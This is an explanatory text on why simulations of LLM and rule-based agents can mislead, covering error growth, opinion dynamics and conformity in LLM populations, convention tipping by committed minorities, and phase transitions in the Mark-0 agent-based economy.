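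Students in both conditions chose nearly the best price given what they expected, so the difference came from their expectations. Part of it follows from Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument. Fehr and Tyran calculated how much one player with correct expectations would speed up adjustment in a group of four. If all four players expected the last average price to continue, prices would take 12 periods to reach equilibrium in either condition. If three expected this and the fourth correctly anticipated their behaviour, adjustment would take only 2 periods with substitutes but still 11 with complements.

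But that can't be the whole explanation, because with substitutes, a sophisticated player who expects others to keep their prices high should choose a price well below the new equilibrium. Most students went straight to the equilibrium instead, which suggests that they expected the others to do the same. Fehr and Tyran classify 49% of the students as having rational expectations after the shock with substitutes, and only 26% with complements. They argue that this is because naive expectations are much more costly with substitutes. In one of their examples, with a particular mix of players, a player who expects the old price to continue is wrong by 2 with complements and by 17 with substitutes, and the larger error is easier to notice and costs more.

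The size of the effect is open to dispute. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some numbers in the payoff tables attracted choices because they stood out more in one condition than in the other. Changing these focal points reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59% without reversing it, so much of the initial gap may come from the layout of the tables. The rest seems to arise because participants saw fewer strategies as viable under substitutes.

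Another of Fehr and Tyran's experiments shows how little a test of individuals can reveal about a group. It concerned money illusion, which means confusing an amount of money with what it will buy. All the prices were complements. Some groups saw their payoffs in real terms, while others saw nominal payoffs and had to divide them by the average price to find their real earnings. When the money supply fell by two thirds, prices took much longer to adjust in the groups with nominal payoffs.

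Fehr and Tyran then had individual students play with three computers that always gave the best reply, and told the students so. Prices adjusted very quickly, and the form of the payoffs made only a small difference. The students themselves hardly suffered from money illusion. In groups of people, however, many expected the others to suffer from it and kept their own prices high, which cut incomes by roughly half while prices were out of equilibrium. A researcher who tested simulated traders one at a time against rational opponents could similarly miss most of the error the traders would produce together.

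### How errors grow over time

Many simulations stop before they settle, so the size of an error also depends on how long they run. Itkin uses a standard bound on the error that accumulates as each step feeds into the next.

Suppose that one step of the simulation, started from the correct state, produces an error of at most e. Suppose also that if two runs begin a step some distance apart, they end it at most L times as far apart. The error after a step is then at most L times the error before it, plus e. Starting from no error, the limit is e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps it is

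e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Te if L is exactly 1.

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 10e | 10e |
| 1 | 10e | 50e | 100e |
| 1.1 | 16e | 1,160e | 138,000e |

If L is below 1, the error can never exceed e/(1 − L), however long the simulation runs. If L is above 1, the bound soon grows too large to be useful. The bounds for the two cases are still fairly close after ten steps, so a short test run is weak evidence about a long one.

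The error can be much smaller than the bound, as the two price rules show. If people forecast the last price plus b, L is 20/21 in both markets, and the bias adds an error of (20/21)b in each step, so the bound approaches 20b in both. Under positive feedback the error also approaches 20b, because every step pushes the price in the same direction. Under negative feedback it settles at about 0.49b, which is 41 times smaller. The bound is the same in both markets because it depends only on the size of the errors, not their signs.

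Independent errors also accumulate more slowly than the bound allows. With L = 1 and errors of typical size e, the typical total after 50 steps is about 7e (the square root of 50 times e) instead of 50e. The bound can also exceed the largest possible error. If a simulated vote share is off by one percentage point per step, the bound may be 1,160 points, but no share can be off by more than 100.

The bound applies to a simulation's path, and some uses don't require the right path. Two runs of a simulated share market may have completely different prices in month 50 but equally large price swings on average. A researcher may therefore still get a good estimate of the typical size of the swings from a simulation that can't predict the price in month 50.

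To use the bound, a researcher needs values of e and L that hold in every state the simulation reaches. Tests of single decisions may not provide them, because a few slightly wrong steps can lead the agents into situations that nobody has tested.

### Errors that cancel until a policy changes

Two errors in a simulation can offset each other so well that its output matches the data. The positive-feedback rule gives a simple example if one rewrites it as

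price = V + k(average forecast − V)

where k is 20/21 and V, the price at which the market settles if forecasts are accurate, is 60. Suppose real traders forecast accurately, so the real price is 60. A modeller mistakenly sets V to 40, and the simulated traders forecast 1 too high. Their bias raises the price by 20, so the simulated market also settles at 60.

Now a regulator limits how much traders can borrow, so they act on their forecasts less strongly and k falls to 1/2. The real price stays at 60, because real traders' forecasts had no bias for the feedback to multiply. In the simulation, the multiplier k/(1 − k) falls from 20 to 1, and the price drops by nearly a third, from 60 to 41. No number of resting prices collected before the policy would have revealed the problem. Comparing forecasts would have, because real traders forecast 60 and simulated traders forecast 61.

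Experiments show that market rules can determine which errors affect the price. Fehr and Tyran describe a study by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser in which people traded an asset after estimating its value from a prior probability and an imperfect signal. Most of them gave the prior probability too little weight. When this led them to undervalue the asset, traders who understood the problem had enough cash to buy every unit on offer, and in the clearest case the average price came much closer to the correct value. When the mistake led them to overvalue it, the traders who understood the problem could sell only the units they owned, and the price stayed close to the mistaken value.

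They could have sold more if the experiment had allowed short selling (selling borrowed assets). In a separate experiment with a longer-lived asset, Ackert and colleagues found that short selling made price bubbles much smaller and less likely. A simulation whose agents overvalue assets might therefore match prices well while short selling is legal, but match them poorly after a ban.

A policy can also change the errors themselves. Robert Lucas argued that people form expectations differently under different policies, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The students in Fehr and Tyran's experiment formed expectations differently when only the sign of the feedback changed. Simulated agents that keep the same bias under every policy can't reproduce such a change. The bias of LLM agents may well change, but a researcher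 would have to check that it changes as people's does.

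## Phase transitions in simulated populations

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

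Suppose the first crowd is real and the second is a simulation of it. The simulation has 99 of the 100 thresholds exactly right and the other off by one, yet it predicts 1 rioter instead of 100. A model can therefore get 99% of its agents exactly right and still be almost completely wrong about the total. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the result depends on which agent is wrong and in which direction. If the modeller had set the same person's threshold at 0 instead of 2, an error of the same size, everyone would still riot. If the error had turned the threshold of 60 into 61, the riot would have stopped at 60 people.

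It is just as hard to infer from the total what the individuals are like. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

### A boundary between two outcomes

The evenly spaced crowd is an extreme case, because each new rioter brings in exactly one more. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve. If a share r of the crowd is rioting, the share at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people with thresholds of r or less. The riot stops growing where F(r) = r. In a very large crowd with an average threshold of 25%, about 1% of people end up rioting if the standard deviation of the thresholds is 10 points, about 4% if it is 12 points, and everyone if it is 13 points.

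The boundary lies at a standard deviation of about 12.2 points. Estimating the standard deviation as 10 when it is really 12 causes only a small error in the predicted riot, but estimating it as 12 when it is really 13 makes a modeller miss the riot almost entirely. A region of settings that produce the same kind of aggregate behaviour is called a phase, and the change in behaviour at its boundary is a phase transition. Simulated economies can have phases too.

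Real people and LLM agents follow their thresholds less exactly than these rioters. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people join or leave by mistake, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew crowds of 100 at random from the bell curve at the boundary. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds ended with nearly everyone rioting, and in the rest the riot failed. With errors, participation rose to 100% within about 25 steps, because people who occasionally joined by mistake filled the gap left by a missing threshold. Crowds of 1,000 needed only 10 steps, but crowds of 10 remained unpredictable.

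This weakens Granovetter's example as a warning about LLM agents, whose answers vary from one call to the next. In a large and noisy population, one wrong threshold will rarely stop a riot. But there is still a boundary between populations that riot and those that don't, and noise shifts it. Macy and Evtushenko also found crowds in which a riot always fails if people follow their thresholds exactly, but sometimes starts if they make mistakes. A simulation with the right thresholds but the wrong amount of random behaviour can therefore end up in the wrong phase.

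### A population that follows the majority

Physicists have studied opinions with models of this kind since the early 1970s, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recount in their review *Opinion dynamics*. One of the simplest comes from the theory of magnets. Each of N agents supports opinion A or opinion B, and the average opinion is

m = (number supporting A − number supporting B)/N

so m is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the population is evenly split. The agents take turns to choose again. An agent that sees an average opinion of m chooses A with probability

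P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The S-shaped function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 and −1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it is shown. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at very large β it always joins the majority. This is a mean-field model because every agent responds to the population average rather than to particular neighbours.

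To find where the population settles, count A as +1 and B as −1. The expected opinion of an agent that has just chosen is P(m) − (1 − P(m)), which equals tanh(βm). In a large population, this is also the new average once everyone has chosen again. The population is therefore at rest when

m = tanh(βm)

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation, but the population may not stay there. For a small majority, tanh(βm) is about βm, so each round multiplies the majority by about β. If β is below the critical value of 1, the majority shrinks and the population returns to an even split, but if β is above 1, the majority grows until the curve flattens.

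At β = 0.9, a lead of 55 to 45 (m = 0.1) shrinks to m = 0.09 after one round and eventually disappears. At β = 1.1, the same lead grows until the population settles at about m = 0.50, with three quarters of the agents on one side. A modeller who measures agents one at a time could easily mistake 1.1 for 0.9, because an agent facing a 55 to 45 majority joins it 55.5% of the time at β = 1.1 and 54.5% of the time at β = 0.9.

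### How a tiny bias grows near the critical point

LLM agents that run on one model often share a preference. A term h inside the curve can represent it, so that the probability of choosing A becomes ½[tanh(βm + h) + 1]. Near an even split, the resting state is then approximately m = βm + h, which gives

m = h/(1 − β)

As with prices under positive feedback, the agents' responses to one another multiply the original bias. They double it at β = 0.5. At β = 0.95 the formula gives 20 times the bias, but the actual figure is somewhat smaller because the curve flattens.

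| Majority force β | Resting m, no bias | Resting m, h = 0.01 | Share supporting A with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |

(Above β = 1, the table gives the state in which A leads. The population can also settle with B in the lead.)

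A bias of 0.01 is very hard to detect in a single agent. When the group is evenly split, it raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 50.5%, and a researcher would need about 40,000 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors. But at β = 1, the same bias produces a majority of 65 to 35. At β = 2, it hardly changes the size of a majority, though it may still help decide which side wins.

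A population near the critical point also takes a long time to settle. Each round multiplies a small deviation from an even split by β. At β = 0.5, the deviation falls to 1% of its original size in about 7 rounds, while at β = 0.95 it takes about 90. A simulation stopped after 20 rounds at β = 0.95 would still show a majority, even though that majority would disappear if the simulation kept running.

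### Measuring the majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured β in ten LLMs. They showed an agent a list of its "friends", each with a random name and an opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The group usually had 50 members. The agent had no memory and wasn't shown its own current opinion. Because LLMs tend to prefer some labels, such as "yes" over "no", they called the opinions "k" and "z" and repeatedly swapped them at random. They varied the majority in the list to measure P(m), and the tanh curve fitted the results for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

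The group's behavior falls into three regimes, depending on β. If β is below 1, the group has no lasting majority. If β is between 1 and about ½ log N (natural log), a majority lasts, but the group doesn't become unanimous in any reasonable time. If β is above ½ log N, the group soon becomes unanimous.

The second limit follows from the adoption curve. In a unanimous group, an agent still chooses the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β), so a round of N choices produces about Ne^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one when β is above ½ log N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

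In most of the models, β fell as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues defined the critical group size as the point where β drops to ½ log N, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above this limit at 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. But Dunbar's number doesn't measure β in people, so the comparison doesn't show whether LLM agents conform as much as humans.

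A group that passes its critical size doesn't immediately lose its large majority. At 30 agents the limit corresponds to β = 1.7, where the mean-field model still puts 96% of the population on one side. Losing unanimity would matter for a team of agents that must all agree, but much less for a simulated electorate.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones behave differently. Itkin repeated the measurement in 2026 with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed the majority, even a weak one, at every group size tested, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, and Itkin estimates their critical sizes at about 1,600, 900 and 1,600, respectively. These critical sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Itkin defines the critical size as the point where β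 falls to 1, and the method overestimates β in small groups.

Itkin argues that the limit comes from reading the list of opinions. Every model recognized a strong majority of 75 to 25 in lists of any length, but some failed to recognize a weak majority in long lists. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, its majority force no longer fell with group size.

The evidence that these models cannot read the list is weaker. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance didn't decline with the length of the list either, and De Marzo and colleagues also found no major decline in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o can apparently find the majority when asked to, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own opinion. In either case, the limit depends on how the prompt presents the group. A simulated platform that shows each agent 1,000 individual opinions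 could be in a different phase from one that shows "52% agree", even with the same LLM and population.

### Populations stuck on the opinion they like less

When β is above 1, a population can settle on either side, even if all its agents prefer the same one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine LLMs and 100 pairs of mostly political opinions. They place the bias slightly differently in the formula:

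P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here a bias of 0.25 has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 0.25 for A.

Take β = 2 and h = 0.25. If the group is evenly split, each agent chooses A 73% of the time. But if the population starts with nearly everyone supporting B, it can remain with about 90% supporting B, because the pull of the majority is stronger than the bias. The unpopular majority is stable as long as h is smaller than

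√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is about 0.02 at β = 1.1, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. In a finite population, a rare run of chance choices could eventually overturn the majority, but this may take far longer than any simulation.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 agents that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some runs moved towards it and others away from it. When 90% did, virtually all runs settled on it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups using the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy, whatever the starting split. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gender and sex pair also had only one outcome.

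More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region with two stable outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then tested the predicted boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less preferred side. For 20 randomly chosen pairs per model, the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that switched to the preferred side. The models ran with little or no reasoning and are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models. But larger models within a family tended to have a higher β, so the problem may persist as models improve.

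When a simulated population can reach either of two outcomes depending on where it starts, the starting state is part of the model. A researcher who always starts with an even split will see only one outcome, and may conclude that the agents' preference decides the result. If the real population started with a large majority against that preference, the simulation would predict a change of opinion that the same agents would not produce from the correct starting state.

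### Agreement without influence

Agents that share a strong bias can also agree without influencing each other. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed small LLMs on a grid and estimated separately how strongly they followed their neighbours and how strongly they preferred one option. The preference was usually stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, it was about eight times as strong as the influence of a neighbour. The populations therefore moved smoothly towards agreement as randomness fell, without a true phase transition. The paper's term for this is "consensus by shared preference".

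*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when agents exchanged written messages over a network. The agents typically reached consensus, but their final position depended on the subject and the models' biases, and very little on their starting positions. In contrast, *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a model from statistical mechanics to several communities of LLM agents and found all of them on the ordered side of the transition, where agents hold strong opinions and either agree or split into opposing camps.

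These results can all be correct, since the experiments used different models, networks and questions. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used meaningless labels to remove as much bias as they could, so their groups show conformity most clearly. Politically loaded questions often reintroduce a strong bias. A researcher can separate conformity from shared bias by starting the same population from opposite majorities. If both runs end with the same majority, a shared bias probably decides the outcome, and if each run keeps its starting majority, the agents are following each other. Hiding the other agents' opinions provides a second check, because agreement due to a shared bias would remain.

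The boundary also depends on which agents see each other. In the standard model of a magnet on a square grid, each site responds to four neighbours. Mean-field theory gives a critical strength of 0.25 for the pull in this model, but the exact value is about 0.44. A researcher who measures β with a prompt that lists the whole population can't directly apply the result to a simulation in which agents see only a few neighbours.

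### Committed minorities

A few committed agents, which never change their minds, can push a population from one stable state to the other. In the mean-field equations with h = 0, overturning an established majority takes about 1.5 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones at β = 1.1, about 10 at β = 1.5, and about 19 at β = 2. The population then keeps its new opinion even if the committed agents leave.

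De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues confirmed this in LLM populations. As they gradually added committed agents, the population kept its opinion and then switched abruptly. When they reversed the process, it switched back at a different point, a dependence on history called hysteresis. On average, the tipping points were close to those predicted, and in some cases fewer than 10% of agents were enough to tip the population.

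Conventions provide a second test, because the agents don't see the population. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had LLM agents play a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five games, and the prompt does not mention a wider population.

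Populations of all four models tested agreed on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even when the agents had shown no preference in their first game. Barrie and Törnberg suspect that the LLMs recognized the game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) dispute this in a published reply.

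An experiment with only two letters, Q and M, traced how such a preference can arise. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They were still neutral in their second game, but in their third they chose M 56.3% of the time. This bias came from how the agents responded to particular histories, so a test of agents without memories would not reveal it. An agent that had failed by playing M against Q, and then failed again by playing Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

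To overturn an established convention, the experimenters added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B. With Llama 3.1 70B, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Laboratory experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. A 25% threshold in an LLM population would be weak evidence of humanlike behaviour, because another pair of words might give a completely different result.

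Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the critical share depends on the size of the population as well as on the model and the two conventions. In small populations it varied from run to run, and as the population grew it could rise or fall before stabilizing. Even in large populations, it could depend heavily on the direction of the change. When the conventions were words for emotions, a group of 3% could move a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the two figures were 21% and 29%. The four models were small and had open weights, so the exact percentages are less important than the range.

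The length of the run also affects the result. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the switch happened within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes a rule-based simulation in which committed agents move around a network. In many of its configurations, the committed minority always overturned the convention if the run was long enough. A reported threshold of 20% in such a model may only mean that smaller groups needed a longer run.

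### Why small test runs mislead

Researchers often test a simulation with a few dozen agents before paying for thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined what researchers can miss with such a test. They recorded the probabilities of four LLMs' choices in every possible memory state of the naming game, then used them to simulate populations of almost any size. The results agreed closely with those from live LLM agents.

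In small populations, the winning word depended largely on early luck. As the population grew, one word won increasingly often, and eventually every time. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% to 100% across the four population sizes shown. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

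A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. If N agents make their first choice by tossing a coin, one side typically leads by 1/√N of the population, which is 0.20 with 24 agents and 0.01 with 10,000. An accidental lead of 0.20 can easily outweigh a weak preference for one word, but a lead of 0.01 seldom does.

Repeating a small simulation many times doesn't reliably show how a large population will behave. A researcher who saw "African" win 63 of 100 small runs might conclude that a large population could settle on either word, when it would always choose the same one. A larger population can also reverse the preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

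However, a larger population can make a simulation less realistic. If the target is a committee of 12 people, chance is part of what the simulation should reproduce, and a run with 10,000 agents would remove it. For a large target, a researcher can increase the number of agents in steps, for example from 50 to 200 to 800, and check whether both the average outcome and the variation between runs have stopped changing. The prompt must stay comparable as the population grows, because a longer list in it can change how the agents behave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that in three newer models, β stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink.

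### When the details matter less

Even large errors in measuring individual behaviour may have little effect far from a boundary. If β is really 4 and a researcher measures 3, the mean-field model predicts a majority of 99.7% instead of 99.97%. An error of 0.2 near β = 1 has a much larger effect, as the comparison of 0.9 and 1.1 showed.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt in three models. The tanh curve appeared every time, but β and h shifted enough that an opinion pair near the boundary could have two stable outcomes with one wording and a single stable outcome with another. For pairs far from the boundary, the wording would not change the number of stable outcomes. A researcher can check whether a pair is near the boundary by measuring β and h with several prompts before running the full simulation. Asking for 100 answers at each of 20 majority sizes takes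 only 2,000 calls to the LLM per prompt.

The same insensitivity makes it harder to validate the agents from aggregate behavior. Populations with β = 2 and β = 4 both reach almost complete agreement, so matching a real population that agrees can't show which value is right. But the two populations would respond differently to committed activists. Without a bias, overturning the majority takes about 19 activists for every 100 ordinary agents when β = 2, and about 41 when β = 4.

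## Fitting a simulated economy to a single history

The majority model has one or two parameters, so a researcher can find its phases by running it at many settings. A simulated economy may have hundreds of parameters. Modellers usually calibrate these to past data, but quite different values can give the same output, and there is only one history to fit. A model can therefore fit that history well and still end up in the wrong phase as soon as conditions change.

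### The Mark-0 economy

Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, built a small simulated economy called Mark-0 to explain the large swings in unemployment in an older and more complicated model, Mark I. Mark-0 treats thousands of firms individually but lumps all households into a single account. Each time step represents about three months.

In each step, households spend a fixed share of their wages and savings, and buy more from cheaper firms. Each worker makes one unit of goods. A firm with more demand than goods hires people, and raises its price if it was charging less than average. A firm with unsold goods lays people off, and lowers its price if it was charging more than average. Hiring and firing close only part of the gap between output and demand in each step. If a firm has 100 workers and customers for 120 units, a hiring speed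 of 0.2 means it hires 4 people. If it has customers for only 80 units, a firing speed of 0.1 means it lays off 2.

A firm whose sales don't cover its wages goes into debt. When the debt reaches a set multiple of the wage bill, the firm defaults, and either a healthy firm or the households pay what it owes. New firms later replace the bankrupt ones, and no shocks come from outside the model.

The basic version has nine parameters besides the number of firms. Gualdi and colleagues found that the long-run outcome depends mainly on the debt limit and the ratio R of hiring speed to firing speed, which is 2 in the example.

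| Phase | Ratio R | Debt limit | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unemployment | Below the critical value | Any | Production collapses and almost nobody has a job |
| Residual unemployment | Above it | Low | Steady bankruptcies keep some people out of work, up to about half of them near the critical ratio |
| Endogenous crises | Above it | Medium | Almost everyone has a job, except during sharp and nearly regular spikes in unemployment |
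| Full employment | Above it | High | Almost everyone has a job, and a few firms go bankrupt all the time |

R matters because random price changes constantly leave some firms with too many customers and others with too few. Suppose ten firms are each 20 units short and ten others each have 20 units too many. With the speeds above, the first ten hire 40 people in total and the others lay off 20, so employment rises by 20. Swapping the two speeds makes employment fall by 20 instead. People who lose their jobs also spend less, so demand shrinks along with production. The firms then face the same imbalance at a lower level, and employment keeps falling until hardly anyone works.

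The critical ratio is a little below 1. An approximate formula by Gualdi and colleagues gives about 0.73 in one of their standard cases, where a price can change by up to 10% per step. Without a debt limit, unemployment jumps from almost 0 to 100% when R falls below the critical value. In Mark I, the central bank's interest rate has a similar effect, because firms that can't afford loans hire more slowly. Unemployment stayed low when the rate was below about 2.1% and the economy collapsed when it was higher, so setting the rate at 2.5% instead of 1.9% would reverse the result.

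The debt limit matters only when R is above the critical value. Above it, firms tend to employ more people than their sales can pay for, so their debts grow. If the limit is low, a few firms fail in every step and new ones replace them. If the limit is medium, many firms approach it together. The first bankruptcies use up household savings, so people spend less, which pushes more firms over the limit. Most firms then restart with fresh money at about the same time, so they get into trouble together again. If the limit is high, households have enough savings to absorb the losses. The crises are emergent, since they aren't written into any of the model's rules.

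Some other parameters can also remove a phase. In the basic version, with fixed wages, the crises disappear if households pay for no more than about 81% of the bankruptcies. When Gualdi and colleagues let firms change wages, this share hardly affected the boundaries between phases. They tried many other variants and kept finding the same four phases. This is good evidence that the phases don't depend on one arbitrary rule, though it comes from the group that built the model.

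### Mapping the phases first

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who helped to build Mark-0, thinks modellers should find a model's phases before they calibrate it. In *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), he argues that a model usually has far fewer phases than parameters, much as water has only three common phases. Precise calibration is often unnecessary well inside a phase, but near a boundary even careful calibration may not be enough. A modeller needs to know where the boundaries are to tell which situation applies.

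A map also shows outcomes that are missing from the data. Bouchaud describes a version of Mark-0 that simulates the COVID pandemic. The simulated economy could recover quickly from a three-month shock that cut households' willingness to spend by as much as half. A nine-month shock caused a prolonged slump unless it was extremely mild. Pre-pandemic data would not have revealed this limit, because the real economy had not come near it.

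Policy can push an economy over a boundary too. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2015), in *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model*, added a central bank that adjusts the interest rate in response to inflation and employment. Moderate adjustments helped the bank reach its targets, but aggressive ones caused large swings in inflation and employment. The closer the economy was to a boundary, the more harm an aggressive policy did. The standard models used by central banks imply that the response should be strong, because people in those models anticipate the policy rationally.

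The Mark-0 researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in Bouchaud's approach. First, firms and central banks would not keep following the same rules during a total collapse, so the model may show how a normal economy becomes unstable, but it is not a credible guide to what happens afterwards. Second, a phase describes where an economy eventually settles, and even a stable version of Mark-0 took about 200 steps, or 50 years, to settle. Hiring practices and credit rules would change long before then, so a real economy might never reach the state it is moving towards.

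### Stiff and sloppy directions

Mapping two parameters is easy, but a later version of Mark-0 has 14, and trying ten values of each would mean testing 100 trillion combinations. To avoid searching them all, *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses a method borrowed from biology. It separates stiff directions, which are combinations of parameter changes that greatly alter the output, from sloppy directions, which hardly alter it.

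To find them, they run the model with each parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered, using the same random numbers. This gives the sensitivity gᵢ, the relative change in output per unit change in the logarithm of parameter i. Logarithms make the parameters comparable, because equal steps are then equal percentage changes. For every pair of parameters, they average the product of the two sensitivities over time and over the random runs:

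Hᵢⱼ = average of gᵢgⱼ

If δᵢ is the change in the logarithm of parameter i, half the mean squared change in output is approximately

½ Σ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs. The table of numbers H is called the Hessian matrix. Its eigenvectors are the directions, and the eigenvalue of each measures how strongly the output responds. A large eigenvalue means a stiff direction.

Suppose the output depended only on the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed. Raising hiring speed by 10% would then change the output as much as lowering firing speed by about 10%. Changing the two in opposite directions would be stiff, while raising both by the same percentage would leave the output unchanged and so be perfectly sloppy, with an eigenvalue of 0. A test that varies one parameter at a time would suggest that both speeds matter, but would not reveal that only their ratio does.

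In Mark-0, the smallest eigenvalues were about 100,000 times smaller than the largest. The distance the parameters can move in a direction before the output changes noticeably is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so they can move about 300 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Estimating the sloppiest direction as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data, more than any economy produces. The standard models that central banks use also turned out to be sloppy.

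The stiffest direction in Mark-0 usually pointed towards the nearest phase boundary, and Naumann-Woleske and colleagues used this to search for boundaries. Their program finds the two stiffest directions at its current settings, picks one at random (usually the stiffer), takes a step in that direction and repeats. It avoids turning back so it doesn't keep crossing the same boundary.

When the program could vary only the debt limit and the interest rate, it found all four phases from one starting point but only two from another. When it could vary all 14 parameters, the most successful starting point no longer led to full employment, and another led only to different levels of residual unemployment. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues state in their abstract that the method recovers all possible dynamics of unemployment, but these results don't support that. They attribute the failures partly to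 their way of comparing runs, which counts two runs as very different even when they have identical crises at different times. The search did show that changing the share of their money that households spend can also move the economy between phases, which the earlier analysis by hand had missed.

Each step of the search needs 560 runs, because each of the 14 parameters is raised and lowered with 20 sets of random numbers. Those runs took about 45 minutes on a desktop processor. A modest simulation with 100 LLM agents cost $5 at June 2025 prices, so each step would cost $2,800. The method also needs numerical parameters, because a researcher can raise a hiring speed by 10% but can't do the same to the wording of a persona.

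### Why a good fit is weak evidence

In one version of Mark-0, firms hire at a speed of 0.2 and fire at 0.1. In another, they hire at 0.4 and fire at 0.2. Both versions have a high debt limit, and R, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed, is 2 in both. Both therefore settle at full employment, and a long record of low unemployment fits either. If a new labour law then lowers the hiring speed by 0.15 in both, R falls to 0.5 in the first economy, below the critical value of about 0.73, and the economy collapses. In the second, R falls only to 1.25, and almost everyone keeps their job.

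Naumann-Woleske and colleagues point out that a model can make good predictions long before anyone knows its parameters precisely, because its output depends on only a few combinations of them. This is true if the prediction depends on the same combinations as the past data. Under the labour law, the absolute hiring speed matters, and the employment record didn't reveal it. Records of how quickly individual firms hire would have distinguished the two economies.

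Gualdi and colleagues similarly expect that calibrating a model like theirs to the history of the whole economy will probably fail, because the model has too many parameters and because policy changes how people behave. They recommend basing the rules for individual behavior on experiments and field studies instead.

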